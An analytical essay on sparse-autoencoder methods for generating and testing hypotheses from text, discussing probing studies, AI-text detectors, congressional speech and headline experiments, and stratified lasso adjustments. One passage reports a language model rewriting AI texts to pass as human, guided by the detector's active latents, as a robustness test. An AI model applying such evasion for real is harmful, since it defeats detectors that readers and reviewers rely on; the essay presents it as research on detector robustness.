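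The ablations also help explain the earlier lead over other methods. Without an autoencoder, the pipeline still produced 30 significant hypotheses, against 24 for NLParam, the best rival, so the other steps account for a minority of the lead. The bottleneck, the ablation most like NLParam, produced only 27, even though it presumably used the full training sets while NLParam used only 20,000 texts on the two larger datasets. So more data would probably not have closed much of NLParam's gap.

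### What a regression can miss

Movva and colleagues do not report how far the lists overlap, so these counts do not show which individual predictors regression missed. The autoencoder added between 15 hypotheses, if each of the 30 from the raw embedding matched a different one of the autoencoder's 45, and 45, if none matched. The mean predictiveness doesn't narrow this range, since two quite different lists can predict equally well.

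Testing for overlap would have taken only one more regression per dataset, with the autoencoder's 20 hypotheses and an ablation's 20 together, because GPT-4o-mini had already annotated the held-out texts with every list. The autoencoder's hypotheses that stayed significant would be the ones that the ablation missed.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little gain in prediction. Before the TopK step, latent $j$ has the score $s_j = w_j \cdot (e - b_{pre}) + b_j$, where $w_j$ is its row in the encoder. A regression that gives each score a coefficient $\beta_j$ computes

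$$\sum_j \beta_j s_j = \Big(\sum_j \beta_j w_j\Big) \cdot e + \text{constant}.$$

This is a regression on the embedding, with the term in brackets as its coefficients, so an ordinary regression on the embedding can predict anything that the scores can predict in this way. Only the later step, which sets all but the highest scores to zero, adds something that a linear regression lacks.

A regression can "miss" a predictor either by not using it or by using it in a way that people can't identify. If surprise predicts clicks and the embedding represents surprise, a regression on the embedding will nearly always use it, but nobody can tell that from the regression's 1,536 coefficients.

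Latents might still improve prediction when there are few texts. A regression with 1,536 coefficients can easily fit noise in a small sample, but one that uses a few meaningful latents might avoid this.

### Classifiers for known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They used autoencoders trained on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B, with between 16,000 and a million latents. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this approach with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to Gemma's activations at the last token.

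Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing a method without knowing which will do best on new data. For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC, first from the five standard methods and then from those five plus the classifiers on latents. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a classifier on latents in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also didn't help when there were very few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

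An earlier report from the AI company Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. On their own tasks, latents at the last token beat the standard methods only 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still limited to one token. When those methods could also use all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

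Latents were also less robust to changes in the texts. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it detected the English phrase rather than the idea.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a similar comparison on 500 concepts. Language models wrote texts that did or did not contain each concept, and each method had to tell them apart. Most methods worked from the activations of two Gemma models, but asking a language model and counting words used only the texts themselves. These are the mean AUCs for some of the methods:

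| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| The latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| The latent whose description names the concept | 0.695 |

The two rows for latents differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing by description gave 0.695 and choosing by labelled examples gave 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from descriptions that pointed to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the automatic descriptions they used tend to mention particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. HypotheSAEs avoids this mistake because it selects latents by the outcome and describes them afterwards. But even the latents chosen by labelled examples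 scored below the simplest supervised methods and only just above word counts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that latents were also worse than linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

AxBench also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output contains a chosen concept. Autoencoders did badly at this too, but Jørgensen and Hansen dispute that result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They found that steering with latents came close to a standard fine-tuning method when labelled data guided both the choice of latents and their descriptions. This again suggests that poor descriptions caused some of the bad results.

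These experiments used general-purpose autoencoders for single tokens, whereas Movva and colleagues trained small ones on embeddings of whole texts from the dataset under study, so the results may not carry over exactly. But they agree with the results on the headlines, where a regression on the latents had an AUC 0.08 lower than one on the embeddings.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern a different task. In the sparse-probing studies, the researcher already has a concept in mind, such as happiness in tweets, and needs a good detector for it. In hypothesis generation, the researcher is trying to find out which concepts predict the outcome. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks. An autoencoder provides a few hundred or a few thousand candidate concepts to choose from,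 while a linear classifier can't list any.

They add that a faulty latent does less harm in a search. Suppose the surprise latent is inactive on half of the headlines that mention surprise. It would miss half the cases if used as a detector, but a search only needs it to suggest the phrase "mentions being surprised". A language model then reads every held-out headline for surprise, without using the latent. Similarly, a language model annotating French texts for mentions of a living room would find them whether or not the "living room" latent is active on them.

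This is a good reply to the claim that poor detection makes latents useless for finding hypotheses. It also fits the ablations, where the autoencoder had an advantage in descriptions but not in prediction. But it is limited in three ways.

The held-out test can reject bad hypotheses, but only among those the method generates. If the surprise latent is inactive on too many headlines that express surprise, its correlation with clicks will be weaker and the lasso may not select it. If no latent corresponds to surprise, the method won't generate a hypothesis about it. The lower AUC of the headline latents suggests that such gaps exist.

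The distinction between known and unknown concepts is also less clear than it looks. Some of the 113 tasks have outcomes that a social scientist might want to explain, such as whether a headline made the front page. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best single latent responded to strings of numbers and had an AUC of 0.78. HypotheSAEs would analyze that dataset in much the same way, by selecting latents that predict the outcome and then describing them. The held-out test only screens out descriptions that don't predict the outcome, so a hypothesis about numbers could pass it, even though it would probably teach a historian nothing about the period.

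The third limit is that researchers can sometimes make discoveries with supervised classifiers too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, yet responded mainly to full stops. This led them to notice a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so a researcher could have found the flaw without an autoencoder.

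Something similar happened with CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and the sentences in question often did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the vote considerably better than logistic regression did, plausibly because the autoencoder wasn't trained on the labels and so couldn't learn their errors.

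In both cases, the researchers found the flaw with latents and then looked for it with a classifier, which is easier than finding it unprompted. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a classifier yields only one coarse feature, the thing it responds to most, while latents can separate many independent ones. Examining a classifier might therefore be enough when one flaw dominates a dataset, but it's a poor way to get a list of 20 predictors. This distinction between one dominant feature and many fits the ablations better than a strict division into known and unknown concepts does.

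Peng and colleagues mention two opposing views. One is that the most important problems, such as steering a language model, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to put more work into autoencoders. They answer that many fields have questions about unknown concepts. The other view is that their distinction between known and unknown concepts is too strong, because autoencoders may turn out to be useful for known concepts as well. They don't rule this out, and they cite several recent positive results. All five of them also developed HypotheSAEs, one of their two main examples of success, so their argument is not independent support for the method.

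The critics take a similar view. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the sparse-probing study, says it seems reasonable to continue with more ambitious uses of autoencoders, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the current ones work very well.

### Detecting AI-written text

AI-text detection is another useful case because fine-tuned language models already do it very accurately, but their predictions come without explanations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to get readable predictors without losing that accuracy.

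The researchers used autoencoders at four layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, with 16,384 latents per layer. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would respond to 50 documents. The researchers kept only latents whose predicted and actual ranks correlated above a threshold, usually 0.7. They then trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the remaining latents, aiming for 30 to 100 active predictors per document, few enough for a person to read.

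They tried this with latents from the ordinary Gemma model and from a version fine-tuned to detect AI text. The training data were 610,000 documents from COLING, a collection covering 41 language models. The table gives AUCs on documents from the same sources and on three collections from other sources.

| Classifier | Same sources | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
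| Regression on over 930 features of style and grammar | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Latents of ordinary Gemma, existing autoencoder | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Latents of ordinary Gemma, autoencoder trained further on these texts | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The classifiers trained on latents did far better than the regression on ready-made style features. On familiar sources, none of these classifiers matched the fine-tuned model, though the one using that model's own latents came close. On unfamiliar sources, the classifier using latents from ordinary Gemma did better than the fine-tuned model once the autoencoder had been trained on similar texts.

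The latents generalised better to new sources than the supervised classifier did, but it's not clear that the autoencoder is the reason. The comparison lacks the obvious baseline, a linear classifier on the raw activations of ordinary Gemma. In the last row of the table, latents from the fine-tuned model generalised no better than the fine-tuned model itself. The advantage on new sources may therefore come from leaving Gemma unchanged, and a linear classifier on its activations might have done just as well. The researchers suspect that ordinary Gemma already represents AI-written text in a way that a linear classifier can use, and they follow Peng and colleagues in treating interpretability as the main benefit of latents.

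The descriptions were most informative on a second dataset, of peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences. Every classifier that the researchers trained on it was almost perfect, including the regression on style, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer any of them. The researchers suspected that something in the data made the task too easy. These are some of the strongest predictors among the latents, with the number of reviews in which each was active:

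| The latent responds to | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| an opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| the word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "see" to direct the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

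Some of these predictors are plausible differences in style. Human reviewers hedge and write in the first person, while the language models praise thoroughness. The double colons and square brackets may instead reflect how the models were told to format their reviews, or how someone assembled the dataset. Readers can see this possibility from the list of predictors, but not from an AUC near 1. The regression on style could probably have found a few of the same predictors, since its features include punctuation and function words such as "I", but it had no feature for "thorough".

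On COLING, one of the strongest latents responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model". The latents from ordinary Gemma and the existing autoencoder responded more to subject matter, including HTML code and software licences. The classifier using these latents may have partly learned which kinds of document in the collection tended to be human-written or AI-written.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched what the classifiers were using. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then compared the change in the classifier's score with the change that the latent's weight predicted. Across the sets of latents, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews and from 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING. In another test, a language model tried to make AI texts pass as human while changing less than 30% of the words. It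 succeeded for at most 8.7% of the texts when given a plain request, and for 60% to 100% after three rounds of editing guided by the list of active latents.

In an informal check, about half of the descriptions examined fitted their latents almost perfectly, but the others were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a latent might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description will leave out this condition and its score will not reflect the omission. The error would show up only when somebody used the description on different texts.

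A researcher who already has a good classifier can also use latents to examine it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks latents by how often a classifier makes a particular mistake, such as labelling science news as business, on the texts that activate them. Five doctoral students tried it on a news classifier and generally liked it, but some doubted the latents because they couldn't tell what certain ones represented or reproduce their behaviour with their own sentences.

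## Tests against findings already published

The comparisons so far leave open which individual predictors an older method missed. Movva and colleagues tested this more directly on two datasets that other researchers had already studied closely. They put the published findings and their own hypotheses into one regression and counted how many of the new hypotheses stayed significant. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a speaker's party, the model is

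$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \gamma_k c_k + \sum_j \beta_j a_j,$$

where $c_k$ measures published finding $k$ in a text, for example by the number of times a phrase occurs, and $a_j$ is the annotation for new description $j$. Each $\beta_j$ now measures what a description adds to the published findings as well as to the other descriptions.

### Partisan phrases in Congress

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy published a list of 300 two- and three-word phrases that mark a speaker's party, 150 for each side. Movva and colleagues counted these phrases in speeches from the 109th Congress, and a regression predicting party from the counts had an AUC of 0.61. They then generated 100 hypotheses instead of the usual 20, and 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74.

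Of the 100 hypotheses the method generated, 33 were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant alongside the phrase counts. That is 85% of the significant hypotheses, but only 28% of all those generated. Generating more hypotheses brought diminishing returns, since the 20-hypothesis run had already produced 15 significant ones. The same held-out speeches apparently served both to select the 33 and to measure the gain, which would inflate the 0.74, though probably not by much with 12,000 speeches.

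A count of the phrase "oil companies", which is on the Democratic list, doesn't distinguish speakers who attack the companies from speakers who defend them. Suppose 100 speeches contain the phrase. The speaker attacks the companies in 60 of them, and 54 of those speakers are Democrats. The speaker defends the companies in the other 40, and only 6 of those speakers are Democrats. A phrase count groups all 100 speeches together, and 60% of them are by Democrats. The corresponding hypothesis, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", separates the 60 critical speeches, 90% of which are by Democrats, from the other 40, 15% of which are. It also covers speeches that attack Exxon by name and never use the phrase.

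Another hypothesis was about speakers who criticize how the government allocates resources by contrasting needs at home with actions abroad. Phrase counts might show that a speech covers both schools and Iraq, but not that the speaker contrasts them.

Despite these advantages, a hypothesis can survive without being a new idea. Anyone who read a few of the speeches containing "oil companies" would notice that Democrats were attacking the companies. Some of the 28 may also have survived because a language model reading for a theme detects it more reliably than a phrase count does. Most ten-sentence excerpts probably contain few of the 300 phrases. In the 20-hypothesis run, "criticizes government policies or actions" had an AUC of 0.63 by itself, higher than all the phrases achieved together.

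Having the language model also annotate the speeches for "mentions oil companies" could separate better measurement from new content. If "criticizes oil companies" stayed significant alongside that annotation, the speaker's attitude would be adding information beyond the subject itself. Movva and colleagues used only the counts.

The phrase list is also a weak stand-in for supervised regression in general, because Gentzkow and colleagues were measuring how far apart the parties' language is, not trying to classify short excerpts as accurately as possible. A regression on the embeddings predicts party better than the 20 hypotheses do, so its AUC is above 0.70. The 28 hypotheses add predictive information to the phrase list, but they might add little or none to that regression.

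### Five hypotheses about headlines

The headline test uses a more recent comparison, *Words That Work* (Batista and Ross, 2024), which combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from more than 60,000 Upworthy headlines. Batista and Ross then tested some of the hypotheses on 1,600 further headline experiments and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour reduced it. References to multimedia, such as GIFs and videos, increased engagement in one of the two settings and reduced it in the other.

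Movva and colleagues tested five hypotheses from this study, all of which had held up when people annotated the headlines. They annotated their own held-out headline pairs for each hypothesis, and the five together predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

That is a survival rate of 100% among the hypotheses tested, or 75% among the 20 that the method generated. The difference from the 85% survival rate on Congress could easily be due to chance. If the five failures had been distributed at random among the 48 hypotheses in the two tests, all five would have been about Congress roughly one time in seven.

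This comparison is fairer in one respect, because both sets of hypotheses are written in words and were annotated by the same procedure. Better measurement is therefore less likely to explain the gain. But the comparison was between 15 hypotheses and five, and Batista and Ross were demonstrating a process for finding hypotheses, not trying to list every predictor of clicks.

The 20 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs had an AUC of 0.69 on their own, so the five published ones added only about 0.01. HypotheSAEs had apparently captured most of what the published findings predict, even though nobody designed it for headlines. The two lists therefore overlap. Among the 15 surviving hypotheses, "mentions actions or initiatives that positively impact a community" (fewer clicks) is close to the published finding about positive human behaviour, and the hypothesis about videos is close to the one about multimedia.

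A hypothesis that repeats a published idea can still be significant in the regression because annotations contain errors. Suppose half of all headlines express surprise, and that these win 60% of the time while the others win 40%. Annotations A and B both record surprise, but from differently worded descriptions. Each is correct for 80% of headlines, and their errors are independent. Among the headlines that A marks as expressing surprise, those that B also marks win 59% of the time, and those that B doesn't mark win 50%. In a sample of 4,400, that gap would be clearly significant, even though A and B express the same idea. When one language model makes both annotations, many of its errors will coincide and the gap will be smaller. Still, a significant coefficient shows only that a hypothesis adds predictive information, and someone has to read the earlier work to judge whether the idea is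 new.

### Earlier studies that counted words

Several teams had already analyzed the Upworthy headlines with dictionaries, which are fixed lists of words for a category such as negative emotion. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used 53,699 headlines from 12,448 experiments to test hypotheses registered in advance. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

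Sad words were associated with more clicks and fearful words with fewer, while angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected all three to increase clicks. "Negative" is therefore a rather coarse category for predicting clicks, and a more specific hypothesis could improve on it.

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) registered eleven hypotheses about wording, tested them on 24,333 pairs of headlines, and found support for seven. Headlines did better if they were longer, contained negative words, or used "I", "he", "she", "they" or "a", and worse if they used "we" or "our". Positive words and "you" had no significant effect. A regression on all eleven features, trained on earlier pilot data, picked the better headline 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

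Dictionaries also misclassify some words. The positive list includes "pretty", which often means "fairly", and "like", which may just connect two parts of a sentence. "Shocking" is on the negative list, so part of the measured effect of negativity may be an effect of surprise. Gligorić and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by removing the most common emotional words one at a time, and their conclusions didn't change.

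Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, took factors thought to attract attention from earlier research and industry advice. They measured these factors from the headlines' wording, validated the measures with human judgement, and tested which factors affect clicks. Many did, but not always in the direction the earlier research suggested. Movva and colleagues summarize one of the findings as showing that words from a dictionary of emotional intensity increase engagement.

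Movva and colleagues argued that their hypotheses are more precise versions of the findings in these dictionary studies, but they did not include those findings in a regression. The table below compares each of the 15 hypotheses with the closest finding in the dictionary studies or in Batista and Ross. The matches are a matter of judgement. Positive separation scores mean more clicks.

| HypotheSAEs hypothesis | Separation | Closest published finding | Relation |
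|---|---|---|---|
| photographs, images or visual representations | 0.26 | multimedia affects engagement | repeats |
| a video | 0.13 | multimedia affects engagement | repeats |
| politicians, government or politics | −0.10 | news about government and the economy gets fewer clicks | repeats |
| initiatives that help a community | −0.16 | positive human behaviour reduces engagement | repeats |
| discomfort or embarrassment | 0.16 | negative words increase clicks | sharpens |
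| a response to offensive behaviour | 0.09 | negative words increase clicks | sharpens |
| being surprised, shocked or unprepared | 0.16 | emotionally intense words increase engagement | sharpens |
| a surprising action or outcome | 0.13 | emotionally intense words increase engagement | sharpens |
| a female subject and her personal journey | 0.14 | "he", "she" and "it" go with more clicks | sharpens |
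| a male protagonist or subject | 0.11 | "he", "she" and "it" go with more clicks | sharpens |
| collective human responsibility or action | −0.13 | "we" and "our" go with fewer clicks | sharpens |
| a direct question to the reader | −0.12 | none ("you" has no significant effect) | no match |
| looking or seeing something | 0.09 | none | no match |
| uniqueness, superlatives or comparisons | 0.09 | none | no match |
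| environmental issues | −0.15 | none | no match |

All 15 hypotheses added predictive information to those of Batista and Ross, but on this reading only four have no published counterpart. Some of those four may not be new either, because questions, comparisons and appeals to the senses are familiar subjects in research on persuasion, and Banerjee and Urminsky drew on a broad range of that research. The hypothesis about environmental issues seems the most likely to be new.

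The seven sharper versions are valuable if their extra precision is correct. An editor can act on "show someone being surprised" more easily than on "be emotionally intense". But there is no regression to confirm the extra precision. Robertson and colleagues mention two headlines for one story about same-sex marriage in California. In one, the Supreme Court has made millions "very, very happy", and in the other, people will be "embarrassed as hell" about the old law. The headlines differ in embarrassment but also in positive and negative wording, so a click on either fits both the coarse finding and the sharper one. Dictionary words are easy to count, and adding the counts to the regression would show whether embarrassment predicts clicks beyond general negativity.

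Some published predictors are also missing from the HypotheSAEs list. Words such as "I" and "my" had the largest coefficient in the study by Gligorić and colleagues, 0.24, so a headline's odds of winning were 27% higher if it alone contained such a word. None of the 15 hypotheses is about writing in the first person or about length. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, studied language that makes group identities prominent. The list has little about such language apart from the hypotheses about male and female subjects. The method may have found some of these predictors and then lost them in the joint test. For example, Upworthy headlines that express surprise are often in the first person, so the surprise hypothesis may account for part of the effect of "I".

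More recent brainstorming has also produced some of the same ideas. The ExperiGen system of Sengupta and colleagues proposed that headlines do better with words that arouse curiosity, such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking". Their example pairs a headline about a secret people keep at work with one about a person who helped others overcome bullying there. This pair also fits the hypothesis that headlines about helping a community get fewer clicks, so it can't show which hypothesis is right.

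All these headline studies used the same archive, so they don't independently confirm each other. The two dictionary studies from 2023 also came out before Matias and colleagues warned about the months of faulty randomisation, which Movva and colleagues excluded. A finding can also be correct for Upworthy without holding elsewhere. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language, but large differences between platforms. The effects of embarrassment and offensive behaviour hypothesised here could easily vary between platforms too.

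### Counting missed predictors directly

To count the predictors that an older method missed, researchers would need its complete list of candidates, including those that failed the significance test. Both methods would also have to generate the same number of hypotheses from the same training texts. Otherwise a predictor may be absent from the older method's results only because the list was short or because a similar hypothesis in the joint regression kept it from reaching significance.

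A language model would then annotate fresh texts for every hypothesis on both lists, with published word-count findings rewritten as descriptions so that neither list benefits from better measurement. The regression should test each list while controlling for the other. Movva and colleagues report how many new hypotheses still predict the outcome after controlling for the old findings, but not how many of the 300 phrases or the five headline hypotheses still do after controlling for the new ones. That count would show how many of the old findings HypotheSAEs missed.

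Supervised regression has no list of hypotheses, but its prediction can serve as a control. Researchers could train a regression on the embeddings, compute its predicted log-odds $s$ for each held-out text, and fit

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \gamma s + \beta_j a_j$$

for each hypothesis $j$. A hypothesis with a significant $\beta_j$ would carry information that the regression had failed to use. One without it may still put into words something that the regression was already using.

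Finally, people who know the field would have to sort the surviving hypotheses into repeats, sharper versions and new ideas, without knowing which method produced them. At least two people should do this independently, since the boundary between a sharper version and a new idea is vague. The 28 surviving hypotheses about Congress would be a good place to start, because their annotations already exist and political scientists would only need to compare them with the literature.

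## Adjusting the selection for confounders

A hypothesis can add to the published findings and hold on unseen texts, yet have little to do with the researcher's question. In the congressional speeches, the strongest Republican marker Movva and colleagues found was "contains the phrase I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. Republicans gave about 52% of all the excerpts, so this score means they gave roughly 80% of those containing the phrase. The next strongest Republican markers were mentions of committee hearings (0.18) and the scheduling of Senate votes (0.17). BERTopic's three strongest Republican markers were also procedural, so the problem is not specific to the autoencoder.

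### Why one party talks more about procedure

The Senate takes up most bills by unanimous consent, meaning a senator asks to proceed and nobody objects. The alternative is a formal motion, which senators can usually debate at length. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017), the majority leader, or someone acting for the leader, by custom makes the requests about the agenda and the timetable. Republicans held the majority in the 109th Congress, so this job fell to them. This explains why the association reverses in other sessions.

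*Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* describes how Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) removed procedural phrases before measuring how differently the parties speak. They treated every two-word phrase in two manuals of parliamentary procedure as procedural, and then added phrases that often appear in speeches full of such language. They set the cut-offs by their own judgement of which phrases were procedural. Some procedural phrases remained, and in the 100th Congress (1987 to 1988) the most Republican phrases included fragments of "I demand a second" and "I withdraw my reservation of objection". Republicans were in the minority then, and a minority party says these things when the other party controls the floor.

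A confounder is a background variable related to both the text and the outcome that can create an association between them. Gentzkow and colleagues adjusted for characteristics that are related to both party and speech, but only where people would not generally regard the associated differences in speech as party differences. Their main example is region, because Southerners and New Englanders use different phrases and tend to elect different parties, but regional expressions are not partisan. They also adjusted for state, chamber, gender and whether the speaker's party held the majority.

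The variables to adjust for depend on the research question. Someone studying how majorities control the Senate would want to keep the hypothesis about unanimous consent, while someone studying policy disagreements would want to exclude it.

The data that Movva and colleagues used don't allow the obvious adjustment, which is for majority status. They come from a single Congress in which Republicans controlled both chambers, so majority status and party are the same variable. Gentzkow and colleagues could separate the two because the speeches they studied run from 1873 to 2016.

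### Associations that vanish or reverse within groups

Here is an invented example with 1,000 excerpts, in which the hypothesis is that Republicans mention specific dates more often.

| Kind of excerpt | With a date | Republican share | Without a date | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 160 | 70% | 40 | 80% |
| Policy | 80 | 30% | 720 | 40% |
| All | 240 | 57% | 760 | 42% |

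Excerpts with a date are 15 percentage points more likely to be by a Republican overall, but 10 points less likely within each kind of excerpt. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because procedural excerpts mention dates more often and are more often by Republicans. The standard lasso step would probably select a latent for dates here, and the held-out test would confirm it, because the overall association is real. A researcher who wanted to know how the parties argue about policy would then wrongly conclude that Republicans mention dates more often when they do so.

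A different problem arises when the direction of an association changes from group to group. If a phrase marks Republicans in one Congress and Democrats in the next, the two associations can cancel, and a lasso on the pooled speeches will then not select the phrase. In the example with dates, by contrast, the association has the same direction in both groups and the opposite direction in the pooled data. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, call both problems sign reversal, but they need different remedies.

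### Two changes to the lasso

Xu and colleagues keep the same autoencoder and descriptions and change only how the lasso selects latents. The researcher supplies the covariates, such as topic or period, and texts with the same covariate values form a stratum.

One method adds interactions, which let a latent have a different coefficient in each stratum. With $Z$ the matrix of activations and $C_1, \dots, C_P$ the columns of covariates, the predicted log-odds of the outcome are

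$$\eta = Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_{p=1}^{P} (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p ,$$

where $Z \odot C_p$ multiplies every activation of a text by that text's value of covariate $p$. Suppose there is one covariate, equal to 1 in Congresses with a Republican majority and 0 in the others. The coefficient of latent $m$ is then $\beta_m$ under a Democratic majority and $\beta_m + \gamma_m$ under a Republican one. For the latent for unanimous consent, these might be −1 and −1 + 2 = 1. The lasso penalizes $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the method ranks latents by the largest absolute value among $\beta_m$ and the $\gamma_{p,m}$. A latent can therefore make the list even if its associations in the two kinds of Congress cancel.

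This method needs enough texts in which the latent is active and the covariate is nonzero. If a latent is active on 1% of texts, a covariate applies to 10%, and the two are unrelated, their product is nonzero on only one text in a thousand. Three covariates also increase the number of candidate columns from 256 to 1,024, not counting the covariates themselves. The adjustment for the covariates is incomplete because the penalty shrinks $\delta$ along with the other coefficients.

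The other method subtracts stratum means. If $g_i$ is the stratum of text $i$, it replaces each activation and each outcome with its difference from the average in that stratum:

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)} .$$

In the invented example, 72% of procedural excerpts are by Republicans, so a Republican procedural excerpt gets the value 0.28 and a Democratic one gets −0.72. A latent that responds equally to all procedural excerpts becomes zero on all of them, so it no longer appears predictive just because Republicans do more of the procedural talking. Regressing these adjusted outcomes on the adjusted date variable gives −0.10, the correct difference within each kind of excerpt.

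Xu and colleagues then weight each text in inverse proportion to the size of its stratum, so that small strata count as much as large ones. The reason for this is clearest with a single latent and no penalty, where the coefficient is an average of the slopes $d_g$ within the strata:

$$\tilde\beta = \frac{\sum_g n_g w_g v_g d_g}{\sum_g n_g w_g v_g} .$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of texts in stratum $g$, $w_g$ is the weight of each text, and $v_g$ is the variance of the latent's activation within the stratum. If all texts have equal weight, a stratum of 5,000 easily outweighs one of 50. Setting $w_g = 1/n_g$ removes the effect of stratum size, but it gives chance patterns in the smaller stratum much more influence.

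The method assumes that an association has the same direction in every stratum. If the slope is 0.2 in one stratum and −0.2 in another, the two can average to zero, and the method would miss the association. Xu and colleagues argue that such reversals are rare in practice, but they cite a handbook on reviews of medical trials. That is weak evidence about political speech, where the association for the unanimous-consent phrase reverses.

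### Tests with planted differences

Xu and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of congressional bills, which people had sorted into 21 topics and 114 subtopics. They divided the summaries into two groups, A and B, and used each summary's group as the outcome.

The imbalance test uses three topics in social policy and three in government and the economy, with 400 summaries per topic. Each topic contributes one subtopic to A and another to B. For health, A might contain summaries about mental health and B summaries about the drug industry. The task is to recover the three social-policy subtopics in A. The imbalance ratio is the share of each social-policy topic's summaries that go into A. At 0.50 the topics are split evenly between A and B, and at 0.20 only 80 of the 400 health summaries are in A. The covariates identify the three social-policy topics but not the subtopics that differ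 between A and B.

For the reversal test, Xu and colleagues chose ten subtopics. They put five in group A and five in group B for bills from before 2011, then switched the groups for later bills. Across all the bills, each subtopic is equally common in both groups. The only covariate is whether a bill is from before 2011, and the task is to recover the five subtopics that began in A.

The table gives the average F1 over ten runs, with hypotheses matched one to one with planted subtopics. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, and an open Qwen3 model annotated the held-out summaries.

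| Method | Imbalance 0.50 | Imbalance 0.35 | Imbalance 0.20 | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum means removed, reweighted | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Stratum means removed only | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Interactions | 0.280 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Plain lasso | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Separation score | 0.340 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.379 |
| Prompting with covariates | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 | 0.325 |
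| Prompting without covariates | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| Random reference | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| Ideal reference | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.788 |

For the random reference, GPT-4.1 described the difference between two arbitrary sets of ten texts. This reference scores well above zero because any description of a topic in the data has some chance of matching a planted difference. For the ideal reference, GPT-4.1 received 20 texts from exactly the two sides of each planted difference.

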